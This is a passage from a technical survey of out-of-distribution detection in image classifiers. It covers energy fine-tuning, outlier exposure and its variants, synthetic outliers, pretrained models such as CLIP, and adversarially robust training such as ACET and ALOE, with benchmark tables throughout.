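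The score works on a finished classifier, but fine-tuning can widen the gap. In place of the uniform target, Liu and colleagues add two penalties, one for ordinary images x with energy above a limit m_in and one for outliers x′ with energy below a limit m_out:

(max(0, E(x) − m_in))² + (max(0, m_out − E(x′)))²

If the limits were −10 and −5, the ordinary image above would have no penalty, and the house number would have a penalty of 2.11², or about 4.5. Training would then lower the house number's logits until its energy reached −5.

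In the paper that introduced energy fine-tuning, the method missed 3.3% of outliers on CIFAR-10, while outlier exposure missed 8.5% with the same data and training schedule. On CIFAR-100, they missed 47.6% and 58.1%. Later results are mixed. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, energy fine-tuning did worse on CIFAR-10, with 18.6% against 15.2%, and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Shah found it clearly better on images of apple leaves.

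The same theory helps explain the weaker results. After ideal training, energy ranks images by q alone, just like the reject class, so it does not reflect uncertainty between classes. It did especially poorly on CIFAR-100 photographs, letting through 65.6%. The theory also implies that ideal energy training leaves the class probabilities as they would be in an ordinary classifier, so an outlier can have high energy and still get a near-certain label. A system that relies on confidence therefore gains from the training only if it also checks the energy.

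Other researchers keep the uniform target and add a term to the loss. In *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) found that after outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, the confidences of outliers and ordinary images still overlapped considerably. Their added term compares each ordinary image in a batch with each outlier, and penalises the network when the ordinary images' confidence does not exceed the outliers' by a set margin. They trained on a cleaned subset of 300,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images because its creators had withdrawn the full collection over offensive content. For the same reason, newer figures for outlier exposure are often based on different training outliers from those used originally.

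Using a margin also makes the method work for generative models. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one to give CIFAR-10 images a higher probability than outliers by a set margin. Its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%. That is still poor, but it corrects much of the model's tendency to give house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10 images, which makes p(x) unreliable for rejecting outliers.

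### Softer labels for outliers

A uniform target treats a school bus as equally similar to a truck and a cat. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that this discards useful information and can shrink the gap in confidence between ordinary images and outliers. They start from the derivative pᵢ − 1/n, which is larger for more probable classes, so every update pulls an outlier's logits closer together. They derive an upper limit on the difference between average confidence on ordinary images and on outliers, and conclude from it that a moderate pull widens this difference but too strong a pull narrows it.

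The formula alone does not establish the second half of that conclusion. If confidence on ordinary images stays the same, the difference is greatest when every outlier gets a confidence of exactly 1/n. Uniform targets can do harm only if they also lower confidence on ordinary images or make the network generalize less well to new outliers. Both are plausible. For example, if buses are outliers and trucks are an ordinary class, a network that learns to disregard wheels and windows on buses loses evidence it needs to recognize trucks.

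AOE replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own output, made by dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. At T = 2, the output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) gives the target (0.68, 0.16, 0.16), and the derivative of the loss with respect to the first logit is 0.22 instead of 0.57. Confidence therefore falls more slowly, and the network keeps its ranking of the classes for longer. The network learns T during training, within a range of 1 to 10, and does not use it afterwards. A very high T would make the target nearly uniform again.

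Wan and colleagues tested the method on version 1.5 of the OpenOOD benchmark with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The table shows the percentage of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary images. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's classes.

| Known classes | Test outliers | No outlier training | Outlier exposure | Extra class | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.2 | 19.8 | 22.6 | 17.4 |
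| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.7 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.7 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 54.8 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 35.4 | 35.2 | 34.3 | 33.1 |

AOE beats uniform targets in every row, but by less than a point on near outliers for CIFAR-100 and by about nine points on far ones. The improvement may not come from the information in AOE's labels about what an outlier resembles, which is the explanation Wan and colleagues give. When they trained networks with random soft labels, which lack that information, the networks let through 50.2% of far outliers for CIFAR-100. Random labels therefore achieved about half of AOE's improvement, although results varied by several points between runs. With a Wide ResNet, AOE's whole improvement on far outliers was only 1.3 points. Wan and colleagues also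 acknowledge that AOE helps little when the training outliers resemble none of the classes, because the softened labels are then nearly uniform.

### How well outlier exposure does in current tests

Ordinary outlier exposure made almost no difference on ImageNet-200, and it lowered AUROC on far outliers from 90.1% to 88.2%. T2FNorm, a method that uses no outliers in training, let through only 25.3% of the far outliers, fewer than any of the outlier-trained networks. The large gains on near outliers for the CIFAR sets may overstate the benefit of outlier training, because some of those test images come from Tiny ImageNet, as do the training outliers, though from different categories.

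In 2025, Li and colleagues similarly found that outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect images from most collections of unfamiliar objects and scenes, but not images of handwritten digits. This is probably because digits look so unlike the photographs used as outliers.

On the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, outlier exposure helps, but other methods now do better. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain confidence threshold missed 75.2% of outliers without outlier exposure and 61.9% with it. Two detectors that analyse the internal features of an unchanged network missed 48.6% and 49.5%.

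Their own method, RecOE, applies the outlier loss to those features instead of to the output probabilities. It learns two sets of directions, one capturing most of the variation among ordinary images and the other among the training outliers. An image counts as an outlier if the second set reconstructs its features better than the first. On CIFAR-10, RecOE let through 4.4% of outliers, compared with 13.8% for outlier exposure. On ImageNet, RecOE let through 36.3%.

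These gains may depend partly on the training outliers. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and 800 others as outliers, RecOE mistook fewer test outliers for known classes than outlier exposure did, but had a lower AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%). Like the energy score, RecOE's score is separate from the class probabilities, so better detection does not mean that the classifier has become less confident.

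Of the four claims about outlier training, the best supported is that it reduces confident errors on familiar kinds of outlier. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, outlier exposure reduced the share of outliers that the CIFAR-10 classifier let through from 63.7% to 3.5% on new images from the collection used in training. The claim about unseen kinds holds for many gross outliers, but much less reliably for near ones and for classifiers with many classes. All these tests use fixed sets of images, so they cannot show whether a new search would still find high-confidence outliers. The loss does not guarantee that there are none, because it is an average over the training outliers and sets no limit on confidence for any other image.

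## Which outliers teach a network to recognise unseen ones

If a network that classifies cats, dogs and horses is trained with only buses and mountains as auxiliary outliers, outlier exposure doesn't directly train its output for television static or donkeys. Whether the network also becomes less confident on those depends on what it had to learn to tell buses and mountains from its own classes.

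### What theory can promise

Every training method needs some assumption about future outliers. Photographs of cats, dogs and horses do not show whether the outliers will be donkeys or static, and a detector that works on one may fail on the other. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that, without strong conditions, no method can learn to detect outliers in general from ordinary images alone. Training on an auxiliary set of outliers in effect assumes that future outliers will resemble those in the set.

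Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived what the bet guarantees. Under certain assumptions, and with high probability:

error on new images ≤ lowest achievable training error + α × L × W + sampling error

"Error" means the average loss on ordinary images plus α times the average loss on outliers. W is the Wasserstein distance between the training outliers and the new outliers, and L limits how fast the outlier loss can change as an image changes. The sampling error shrinks as the training sets grow.

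The middle term comes from pairing each new outlier with a training outlier so that the average distance within pairs, W, is as small as possible. Within a pair, the loss can differ by at most L times the distance, so the average loss on new outliers is at most L × W higher than on the training outliers. Suppose the cat, dog and horse network has an average loss of 1.2 on its training outliers, close to the minimum of 1.10. If L is 2 and W is 0.3, the average loss on new outliers is at most 1.8. But a loss of 1.8 is compatible with about 85% confidence in "cat", so the guarantee is already weak at this distance.

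The bound is only an upper limit, so a large distance does not mean that training will fail. For example, the house-number classifier trained with photographs as outliers detected emojis almost perfectly. Two images can differ in nearly every pixel and still share the features that distinguish them from house numbers.

The same paper also proposes a method for reducing the distance. The method trains on the worst collection of outliers within a distance ρ of the auxiliary set, which can bring the training outliers up to ρ closer to the new ones. In practice, it alters the network's internal features for each outlier rather than the outlier's pixels. On the CIFAR sets, this lowered FPR95 by 2.0 to 13.5 percentage points compared with ordinary outlier exposure.

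### Diversity, number and closeness

The simplest way to make outliers is to add noise to the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. A network can solve this task by assigning equal probability to every class whenever it detects noise, without learning anything more about the classes it is meant to recognise, such as cats.

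Pure noise has a stronger theoretical case than real photographs. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that a classifier trained to separate ordinary images from uniform noise would, with unlimited data, find the region where ordinary images are concentrated. But the space of possible images has so many dimensions that filling it would take a massive number of noise samples. Real photographs cover far less of the space, but the parts they cover are more likely to matter.

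Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of diversity with AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers. AUPR is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 100%. Suppose a test set contains two outliers and ten ordinary images, and the detector ranks the outliers as the first and fourth most suspicious images. Precision is 100% at the first outlier and 50% at the second, so the AUPR is about 75%. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. The tests had one outlier for every five ordinary images, so random guessing would score about 17%.

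The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network on outliers from a limited number of CIFAR-100 classes. Average AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. In their main experiment, a CIFAR-10 network scored 59.2% without outlier training and 90.5% after training on outliers from Tiny Images, a much more varied collection.

Adding classes also added images, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs per class, but the number of images probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Reducing the Tiny Images set to 50,000 images, as many as in the entire CIFAR-100 training set, barely changed the results. So with similar numbers of images, the more varied source seems to have been better.

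How diverse the outliers must be may depend on the known classes. Ten classes of outlier helped the CIFAR-10 network considerably, but when the researchers reversed the roles and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 network, detection hardly improved. A network with 100 classes has many more class boundaries, and outliers from ten classes may lie near only a few of them.

The training outliers need not look like the test outliers. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, training on Tiny Images raised AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. When the test outliers are close to the known classes, it matters more that the training outliers are close to them too. Training the Places365 network on outliers that were mostly objects raised its AUROC on unseen types of scene only from 61.5% to 63.1%.

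Training outliers from the same source as the test outliers may still not resemble them closely enough. Both CIFAR sets are subsets of Tiny Images, so the CIFAR-100 network trained on outliers from the same collection as its CIFAR-10 test images. FPR95 still barely improved, and AUPR dropped from 34.3% to 32.6%. The two sets have some similar classes, such as pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and trucks in CIFAR-10, and a random sample of web photographs may contain few examples that help a network tell them apart.

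Hendrycks and colleagues gave the most difficult outliers more weight, which improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made the network slightly worse at detecting noise. An auxiliary set of only near outliers would probably have the same drawback.

### Real and synthetic outliers

Synthetic outliers could in principle be placed exactly where they would be most useful for training. An early method trained the classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The classifier learned to assign low confidence to generated images near its decision boundary.

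Hendrycks and colleagues compared this method with real outliers. On CIFAR-10, GAN images raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% but also raised FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers then raised AUROC to 97.2% and cut FPR95 to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC was 67.2% without outliers, 69.3% with the GAN and 77.9% after fine-tuning on real outliers. The GAN method's settings were originally tuned separately for each kind of test outlier, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not allow. The GAN also could not reliably generate larger images.

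Other methods create outliers directly in feature space, the network's internal representation, rather than as images. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) draws points from the sparse edge of each class's cluster. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports that VOS did almost as well as real outliers in object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. Its AUROC was 88.7%, compared with 90.2% for outlier exposure with photographs from a separate collection.

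Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, create near outliers by mixing the features of two ordinary images from different classes. They rely on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their average, and the class averages lie at the same distance m from a common centre, spread evenly around it. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and a point halfway between cat and dog lies only m/2 from the centre. For C classes, a mix with shares t and 1 − t lies at distance

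m × √(1 − 2t(1 − t)(1 + 1/(C − 1)))

With 100 classes, the halfway point lies about 0.70m from the centre. BootOOD trains the network to place such mixes closer to the centre than ordinary images. It uses an extra output for this, which it discards after training.

The table shows AUROC on near outliers in the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. The BootOOD figures come from the BootOOD paper, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues. NPOS is another method that creates outliers in feature space.

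| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence threshold | 88.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% |
| VOS | 87.7% | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| NPOS | 89.8% | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| BootOOD | 92.4% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| Outlier exposure with real images | 94.8% | 88.3% | 84.8% |

The promising result for VOS in object detection does not carry over to image classification, where its scores are almost identical to those of the energy score on an ordinary network (87.6%, 80.9% and 82.5%). NPOS did worse than ordinary training on near outliers for two of the three sets, but reached 94.5% on far outliers for ImageNet-200, compared with 90.1% for ordinary training.

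BootOOD is the strongest of the synthetic methods here. Its paper reports that it beats outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, but Zhang and colleagues' figure for outlier exposure is more than five points higher. BootOOD also needs a different scoring rule for each dataset. It is designed to make the length of the feature vector informative, yet scoring by this length gives only 43.1% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing, compared with 92.4% on CIFAR-10.

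Diffusion models, which many current image tools use, could overcome the GAN's main limitation because they can generate varied, realistic pictures at high resolution. But researchers would still have to decide which pictures to generate. A request for something slightly unlike a horse might produce a donkey, which is a useful near outlier, or just an unusual horse. A diffusion model also learns from a very large collection of real images, so its outliers, unlike BootOOD's, depend on outside data.

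### Learning from a handful of outliers

Liznerski and colleagues found that very few real outliers can be enough for anomaly detection, which is an easier task. The training images belong to a single "normal" category, and the network only has to decide whether a new image belongs to it, without also distinguishing between classes. In their main test, one class, such as aeroplanes, was normal and the other classes in the dataset were anomalies.

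On 30 ImageNet classes, a standard two-way classifier trained on normal images and a large outlier set reached an average AUROC of 97.7%. The best earlier method without outliers reached 91.6%, and the classifier needed only about 256 random outliers to beat it. With fewer than about 32 outliers on ImageNet, a network trained to map normal images close to a central point and outliers away from it did better than the two-way classifier, probably because it captures something about normal images that does not depend on the outliers.

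They then looked for the best and worst single outlier. For the first ten of the ImageNet classes, the best choice gave the central-point network an AUROC of 79.3% and the two-way classifier 75.5%. With the worst choice, the two-way classifier fell to 26.3%, far below chance. They chose each image using the test results, so someone picking one outlier in advance could not expect to reach 79.3%. Outliers with colours similar to those of the normal images were more often among the worst choices. A network trained on only one outlier may learn to reject a feature that normal images also have.

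The result weakens as the task becomes more like ordinary classification. When the researchers combined all but one class into a varied normal category, the networks needed more outliers to do well. Training on random photographs also helped little when the anomalies were subtle. On pictures of manufactured goods, where an anomaly might be a damaged screw, the two outlier-trained networks had AUROCs of about 70% and 66%, while a specialised method reached about 99%.

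### Larger images and more classes

Zhang and colleagues, like Wan and colleagues, found little benefit from outlier exposure on ImageNet-200, which should be a favourable test because its training outliers, photographs from the other 800 ImageNet classes, are realistic, numerous and diverse. AUROC rose only from 83.3% to 84.8% on near outliers and fell from 90.1% to 89.0% on far ones. On CIFAR-10, AUROC on far outliers rose from 90.7% to 96.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them.

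They did not test outlier exposure on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because it was hard to find training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers, and no such method had yet worked there. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested it on ImageNet and on three datasets that distinguish bird species, car models and aircraft types. They took training outliers from Places, a set of scene images, and YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs. The table gives AUROC on the easy and then the hard unseen classes, with the largest logit as the score.

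| Known classes | No outlier training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| Birds | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
| Cars | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

Training on outliers from Places improved results slightly on ImageNet and worsened them everywhere else. YFCC15M, the larger and more general collection, made every result worse, so size and variety alone are not enough to improve detection. On CIFAR-10, the same researchers had raised average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6% with outlier exposure.

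They attribute the difference to how much the training outliers overlapped with the test outliers. The two kinds of outlier produced similar distributions of the strongest activation in the network's last block on CIFAR-10, but less similar ones on the larger datasets. The strongest activation is a coarse measure of similarity, but the explanation agrees with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion and with the theoretical bound. Overlap does not explain why detection became worse than it was without training outliers. Perhaps training the network to make low-confidence predictions on landscapes and street scenes weakened the features that distinguish bird species.

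Outlier exposure did help on the full ImageNet in Shen and colleagues' tests, so the benefit at this scale seems to depend heavily on the auxiliary set and the test.

The evidence is better for gross outliers that are not photographs. Textures are the only such images in ImageNet-200's far group. Hendrycks and colleagues' Places365 network had 365 classes and 1.8 million training photographs. After outlier exposure, its FPR95 fell from 37.1% to 9.4% on Gaussian noise, from 73.7% to 0.1% on computer-drawn blobs and from 59.1% to 0.0% on icons and emojis. Outlier exposure can therefore work on images that look nothing like photographs even when the network has many classes.

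Methods without an auxiliary set are often a better choice for photographic outliers. On ImageNet-200, ASH, a method that removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing a score, reached an AUROC of 93.9% on far outliers without retraining the network. On the full ImageNet, combining ASH with training on distorted copies of ordinary images raised AUROC on near outliers from 76.0% to 82.2%.

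### Networks that have already seen many images

Large pretrained networks have already learned about many objects outside the classifier's list, which changes the comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on ImageNet without outlier training. CLIP, used without further training, detected far outliers much better than a network of the same type trained only on ImageNet, but its results on near outliers were mixed. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, did better on both kinds with a simple classifier on top.

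Liznerski and colleagues measured how outlier training affects CLIP's anomaly detection. Their untrained detector compares an image with the captions "a photo of a [normal class]" and "a photo of something". They then fine-tuned CLIP on normal images and outliers. The table gives average AUROC.

| Source of the normal class | CLIP without training | CLIP after training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 99.88% | 99.90% |
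| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Bird species | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Textures | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Clothing in greyscale | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 59.0% | 96.0% |

CLIP was already nearly perfect on everyday photographs, so training could improve it very little. Training helped most with handwritten digits, where CLIP started barely above chance and the training outliers were handwritten letters. These gains are not due to outliers alone, because fine-tuning also trained CLIP on the normal images for the first time. CLIP's original 400 million training images may also have included many objects that count as anomalies in the test, although its developers found that removing overlapping images made little difference on average.

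Shah's apple-leaf classifier is a more modest example of pretraining, closer to what a small organisation might use. It started from ImageNet weights and learned to sort leaves into five classes, four diseased and one healthy. The auxiliary set was 1,600 photographs selected because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them.

| Test outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
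|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 48.2% | 87.3% | 100.0% | 55.1% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 93.3% | 94.2% | 27.6% |
| Flowers | 41.5% | 82.6% | 100.0% | 84.7% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the starting AUROC for flowers is 58%, which would still leave a large improvement.)

Outlier exposure was still useful after pretraining on ImageNet. Before outlier exposure, the classifier was on average more confident about cars than about leaves. But the result on flowers, the nearest of the three test sets, would be hard to use in an orchard. AUROC averages over all pairs of images, while FPR95 is sensitive to the minority with badly placed scores, and there were evidently enough of those to raise it. Replacing softmax with independent yes-or-no outputs, without training on any outliers, gave a lower FPR95 on flowers, at 74.5%.

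Cars were also much harder to detect than textures, although a person would find both equally unlike a leaf. An auxiliary set that its designer considers close to or distant from the in-distribution images may not be so for the network.

### Known classes in the auxiliary set

Large collections of web images are likely to contain some images of the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the exact CIFAR pictures from Tiny Images, but other photographs of cats and trucks remained. These images make the training contradictory, because the network is trained to label one cat confidently and to be unsure about another.

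The loss shows how much harm this can do. Suppose cat photographs have a total weight a in the ordinary loss and b in the outlier loss. If the network cannot tell the two groups apart, the probability of "cat" that minimises the combined loss is

(a + b/n) / (a + b)

where n is the number of classes. With three classes and λ = 0.5, cats that are equally common in both sets have weights of 1 and 0.5, and the ideal confidence is 77.8%. If cats are only a tenth as common among the outliers, it is 96.8%. A little contamination therefore costs little confidence, and "cat" remains the most probable label. With an extra class, the probability of "cat" would be a / (a + b), so a network would start to reject cats once b exceeded a.

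To build an auxiliary outlier set for CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues started with 800 ImageNet classes and used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove 203 related to the CIFAR classes. Such a strict filter helps keep images of the known classes out of the outlier set, but it also discards some of the near outliers from which a network would learn the finest distinctions.

Another approach is to use a training method that tolerates contamination. Shah tested one such method, WOODS, on an unlabelled mixture of about 1,500 apple leaves and the same 1,600 outliers. WOODS trains the network to reject as much of the mixture as possible, subject to two limits. The network may reject only a small share of the labelled leaves, which are known to be ordinary, and its classification loss must stay below a set level. If it rejected the leaves in the mixture, it would also reject similar labelled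 leaves and break the first limit.

WOODS reached an AUROC of 77.7% on cars, 87.4% on textures and 76.2% on flowers. These scores are six to ten points below outlier exposure with clean outliers, but well above the untrained starting point. The method was difficult to tune, and Shah had to cap one of its penalties to keep the outlier term from overwhelming the rest of the loss. Shah did not try ordinary outlier exposure on the same mixture, so it is unclear how much the two limits contributed to the result.

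## Searching for the worst image near each outlier during training

Outlier exposure lowers a network's confidence on its training outliers, but the network can still label slightly different images with near certainty. Hein and colleagues therefore searched near each outlier during training for the image that the network classified with the highest confidence, and trained the network to give that image low confidence.

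### Training on noise and on altered noise

Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), has no search. It resembles outlier exposure, with noise images z as the outliers and a slightly different loss:

average of −log p_y(x) over ordinary images + λ × average of log c(z) over noise images

Here c(z) is the network's confidence on z. Like the outlier exposure loss, log c(z) is lowest when all classes get equal probability, but it has a smaller gradient on the worst errors. If the network outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for an aeroplane, with 0.90 for cat, the derivative of log c(z) with respect to the cat logit is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, compared with 0.57 for outlier exposure. This may be why Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found this loss harder to optimise and went back to the uniform target.

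Half of the noise images start as training images with scrambled pixels, and the other half start as random pixel values. Blurring turns the speckle into soft blobs, and stretching the contrast then restores the full range from dark to bright. Each batch contains as many noise images as ordinary ones.

The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), replaces each noise image with the worst image near it:

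average of −log p_y(x) over ordinary images + λ × average over noise images z of [maximum of log c(u) over all images u within ε of z]

"Within ε" means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, on a scale from 0 for dark to 1 for bright. Computing the maximum confidence exactly is infeasible, so a search approximates it. The search calculates how each pixel value affects confidence, shifts every value by 0.0075 in the direction that raises confidence, and repeats this 40 times without exceeding the limit, ε = 0.3. This limit allows a large change, but altered noise still looks like noise, so the training is unlikely to make the network unsure about a real cat.

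A toy example shows why adding more noise images would not have the same effect as the search. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose one logit is a weighted sum of them, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a noise image gets 10% confidence in each of ten classes. Changing every value by 0.3 in the direction that increases the logit raises it by 3,072 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 9.2, and confidence in that class rises to 99.9%. If the direction of each change is random, the changes mostly cancel out and the logit typically moves by only 0.17. An increase of that size gives 11.6% confidence. Random sampling will practically never produce the image that the search finds.

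The table shows mean maximum confidence for three CIFAR-10 networks. Hein and colleagues tested them on altered noise using 200 search steps, instead of the 40 used in training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Fresh noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered by a search | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
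| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet photographs without CIFAR-10's classes | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

CEDA lowered the network's confidence on noise, but not on the images around it. ACET largely fixed this, with an AUROC of 99.9% on altered noise, compared with 3.2% for CEDA. Neither method helped with photographs, and Hein and colleagues attribute this to photographs being structured more like the known classes. Results on house numbers may have improved because many of those images are smooth patches of colour, rather like blurred noise.

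Training on noise helped more when the known classes were simpler. A house-number classifier's average confidence on classroom photographs was 72.2% after ordinary training, 36.4% after CEDA and 14.8% after ACET. For handwritten digits, CEDA was enough to keep confidence low on noise altered by the search, at 10.2% compared with 16.2% for ACET. But even ACET lowered the digit classifier's confidence on handwritten letters only from 82.1% to 75.2%.

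### A side effect on adversarial examples

ACET partly protects against adversarial examples, even though it never trains on them. Hein and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 test images by up to 0.1 per pixel value. Confidence on the altered images averaged 100.0% for the ordinary network and for CEDA, but 63.3% for ACET. Detection was still unreliable. AUROC rose from 3.4% to 51.2%, which is about chance, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images would still accept 59.0% of the altered ones. The effect was stronger for house numbers, where ACET's confidence averaged 36.9%, and weaker for CIFAR-100, where it averaged 86.3%.

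Augustin and colleagues measured how often networks still label altered images correctly. They limited the L2 distance of each alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. At a distance of 0.5, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled none of the altered images correctly, while a network trained with ACET labelled 52.3% correctly. They attribute the difference to training on altered outliers, which they say makes confidence less sensitive to incidental features, including in ordinary images.

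### Outlier exposure under the same test

Real photographs are better training outliers than noise for many purposes, but ordinary outlier exposure may not withstand a search for images near each outlier that receive high confidence. The usual measure is worst-case AUROC, which is the AUROC after a search has altered every outlier, within a set limit, to raise the classifier's confidence as far as possible. The ordinary images stay unchanged.

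In the earlier example, the ordinary images had confidences of 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 88%, and the AUROC was 84%. If a search can raise the confidences of the five outliers to 99.5%, 98.5%, 97.5%, 96% and 93%, the ordinary image has the higher confidence in only 10 of the 25 pairs, and the worst-case AUROC is 40%. The worst-case AUROC can fall below the 50% expected from random guessing because the search alters the outliers to raise their confidences. It is 0% if the network labels every altered outlier more confidently than any ordinary image.

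In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) ran this test on CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 0.01 per pixel value, which is hardly visible. All the outlier-trained networks, including CEDA and ACET, which had originally used noise, were trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. ACET also used the uniform target from outlier exposure, and both changes improved it.

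Each cell gives the AUROC on unaltered outliers, followed by the worst-case AUROC that the searches found.

| Test outliers | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 84.3% / 13.0% | 92.4% / 11.0% | 91.8% / 31.9% | 90.7% / 74.5% |
| House numbers | 87.7% / 10.6% | 97.6% / 3.7% | 97.9% / 25.7% | 96.6% / 88.0% |
| Classrooms | 88.9% / 13.6% | 98.9% / 20.0% | 98.9% / 53.9% | 98.3% / 91.2% |
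| Uniform noise | 90.8% / 56.4% | 98.7% / 75.7% | 97.3% / 70.5% | 99.7% / 98.9% |

Outlier exposure clearly improved detection of unaltered outlier photographs, but its worst-case AUROC on two of the three photographic sets was lower than that of a network trained without outliers. In one example, the network had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, but its confidence became high after a search made changes too small to matter to a person. Training had lowered confidence on the photograph itself, but not on every image close to it.

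ACET did much better, and its ordinary AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs was only 1.7 points lower than that of outlier exposure. None of the test sets were used to train it, so its protection also extended to images near new outliers.

ACET's results depend on the task. For a house-number classifier, a search with a limit of 0.03 cut outlier exposure's AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs from 100.0% to 60.2%, while ACET still reached 99.4%. A digit classifier trained with ACET separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 95.9%, but a search with a limit of 0.3 cut this to 61.5%. Its average confidence on unaltered letters was 75.0%, so a system that treats confidence as the chance of being right would still greatly overestimate its accuracy on them.

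### Searching around ordinary images as well

An outlier detector can also fail by rejecting an image it should accept. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, give the example of a driving system. Small changes might make a mailbox pass as a stop sign, or make the detector reject a real stop sign so that the car does not brake. Their method, ALOE, searches around both kinds of training image:

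average over ordinary images x of [maximum of −log p_y(u) over u within ε of x] + λ × average over outliers x′ of [maximum of H(U, p(u)) over u within ε of x′]

For ordinary images, the search looks for changes that make the correct label less probable. For outliers, it looks for changes that move the output away from uniform. The changes are limited to 1/255, one brightness level in a standard image file.

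The tests altered ordinary images to lower the classifier's confidence and altered outliers to raise it. The table gives AUROC averaged over six kinds of photographic outlier.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, altered | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 10.3% | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 87.7% | 2.9% |
| Search around ordinary images, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% | 41.3% |
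| Search around ordinary images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 83.7% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement over outlier exposure comes from searching around ordinary images, partly because the test alters those images too. That alteration also means these figures are not worst-case AUROCs in the usual sense. For CIFAR-100, the protection is still too weak for practical use, because a threshold that accepts 95% of altered ordinary images would also accept 92.0% of altered outliers. The test search took only ten steps, so a longer one might lower the AUROCs further.

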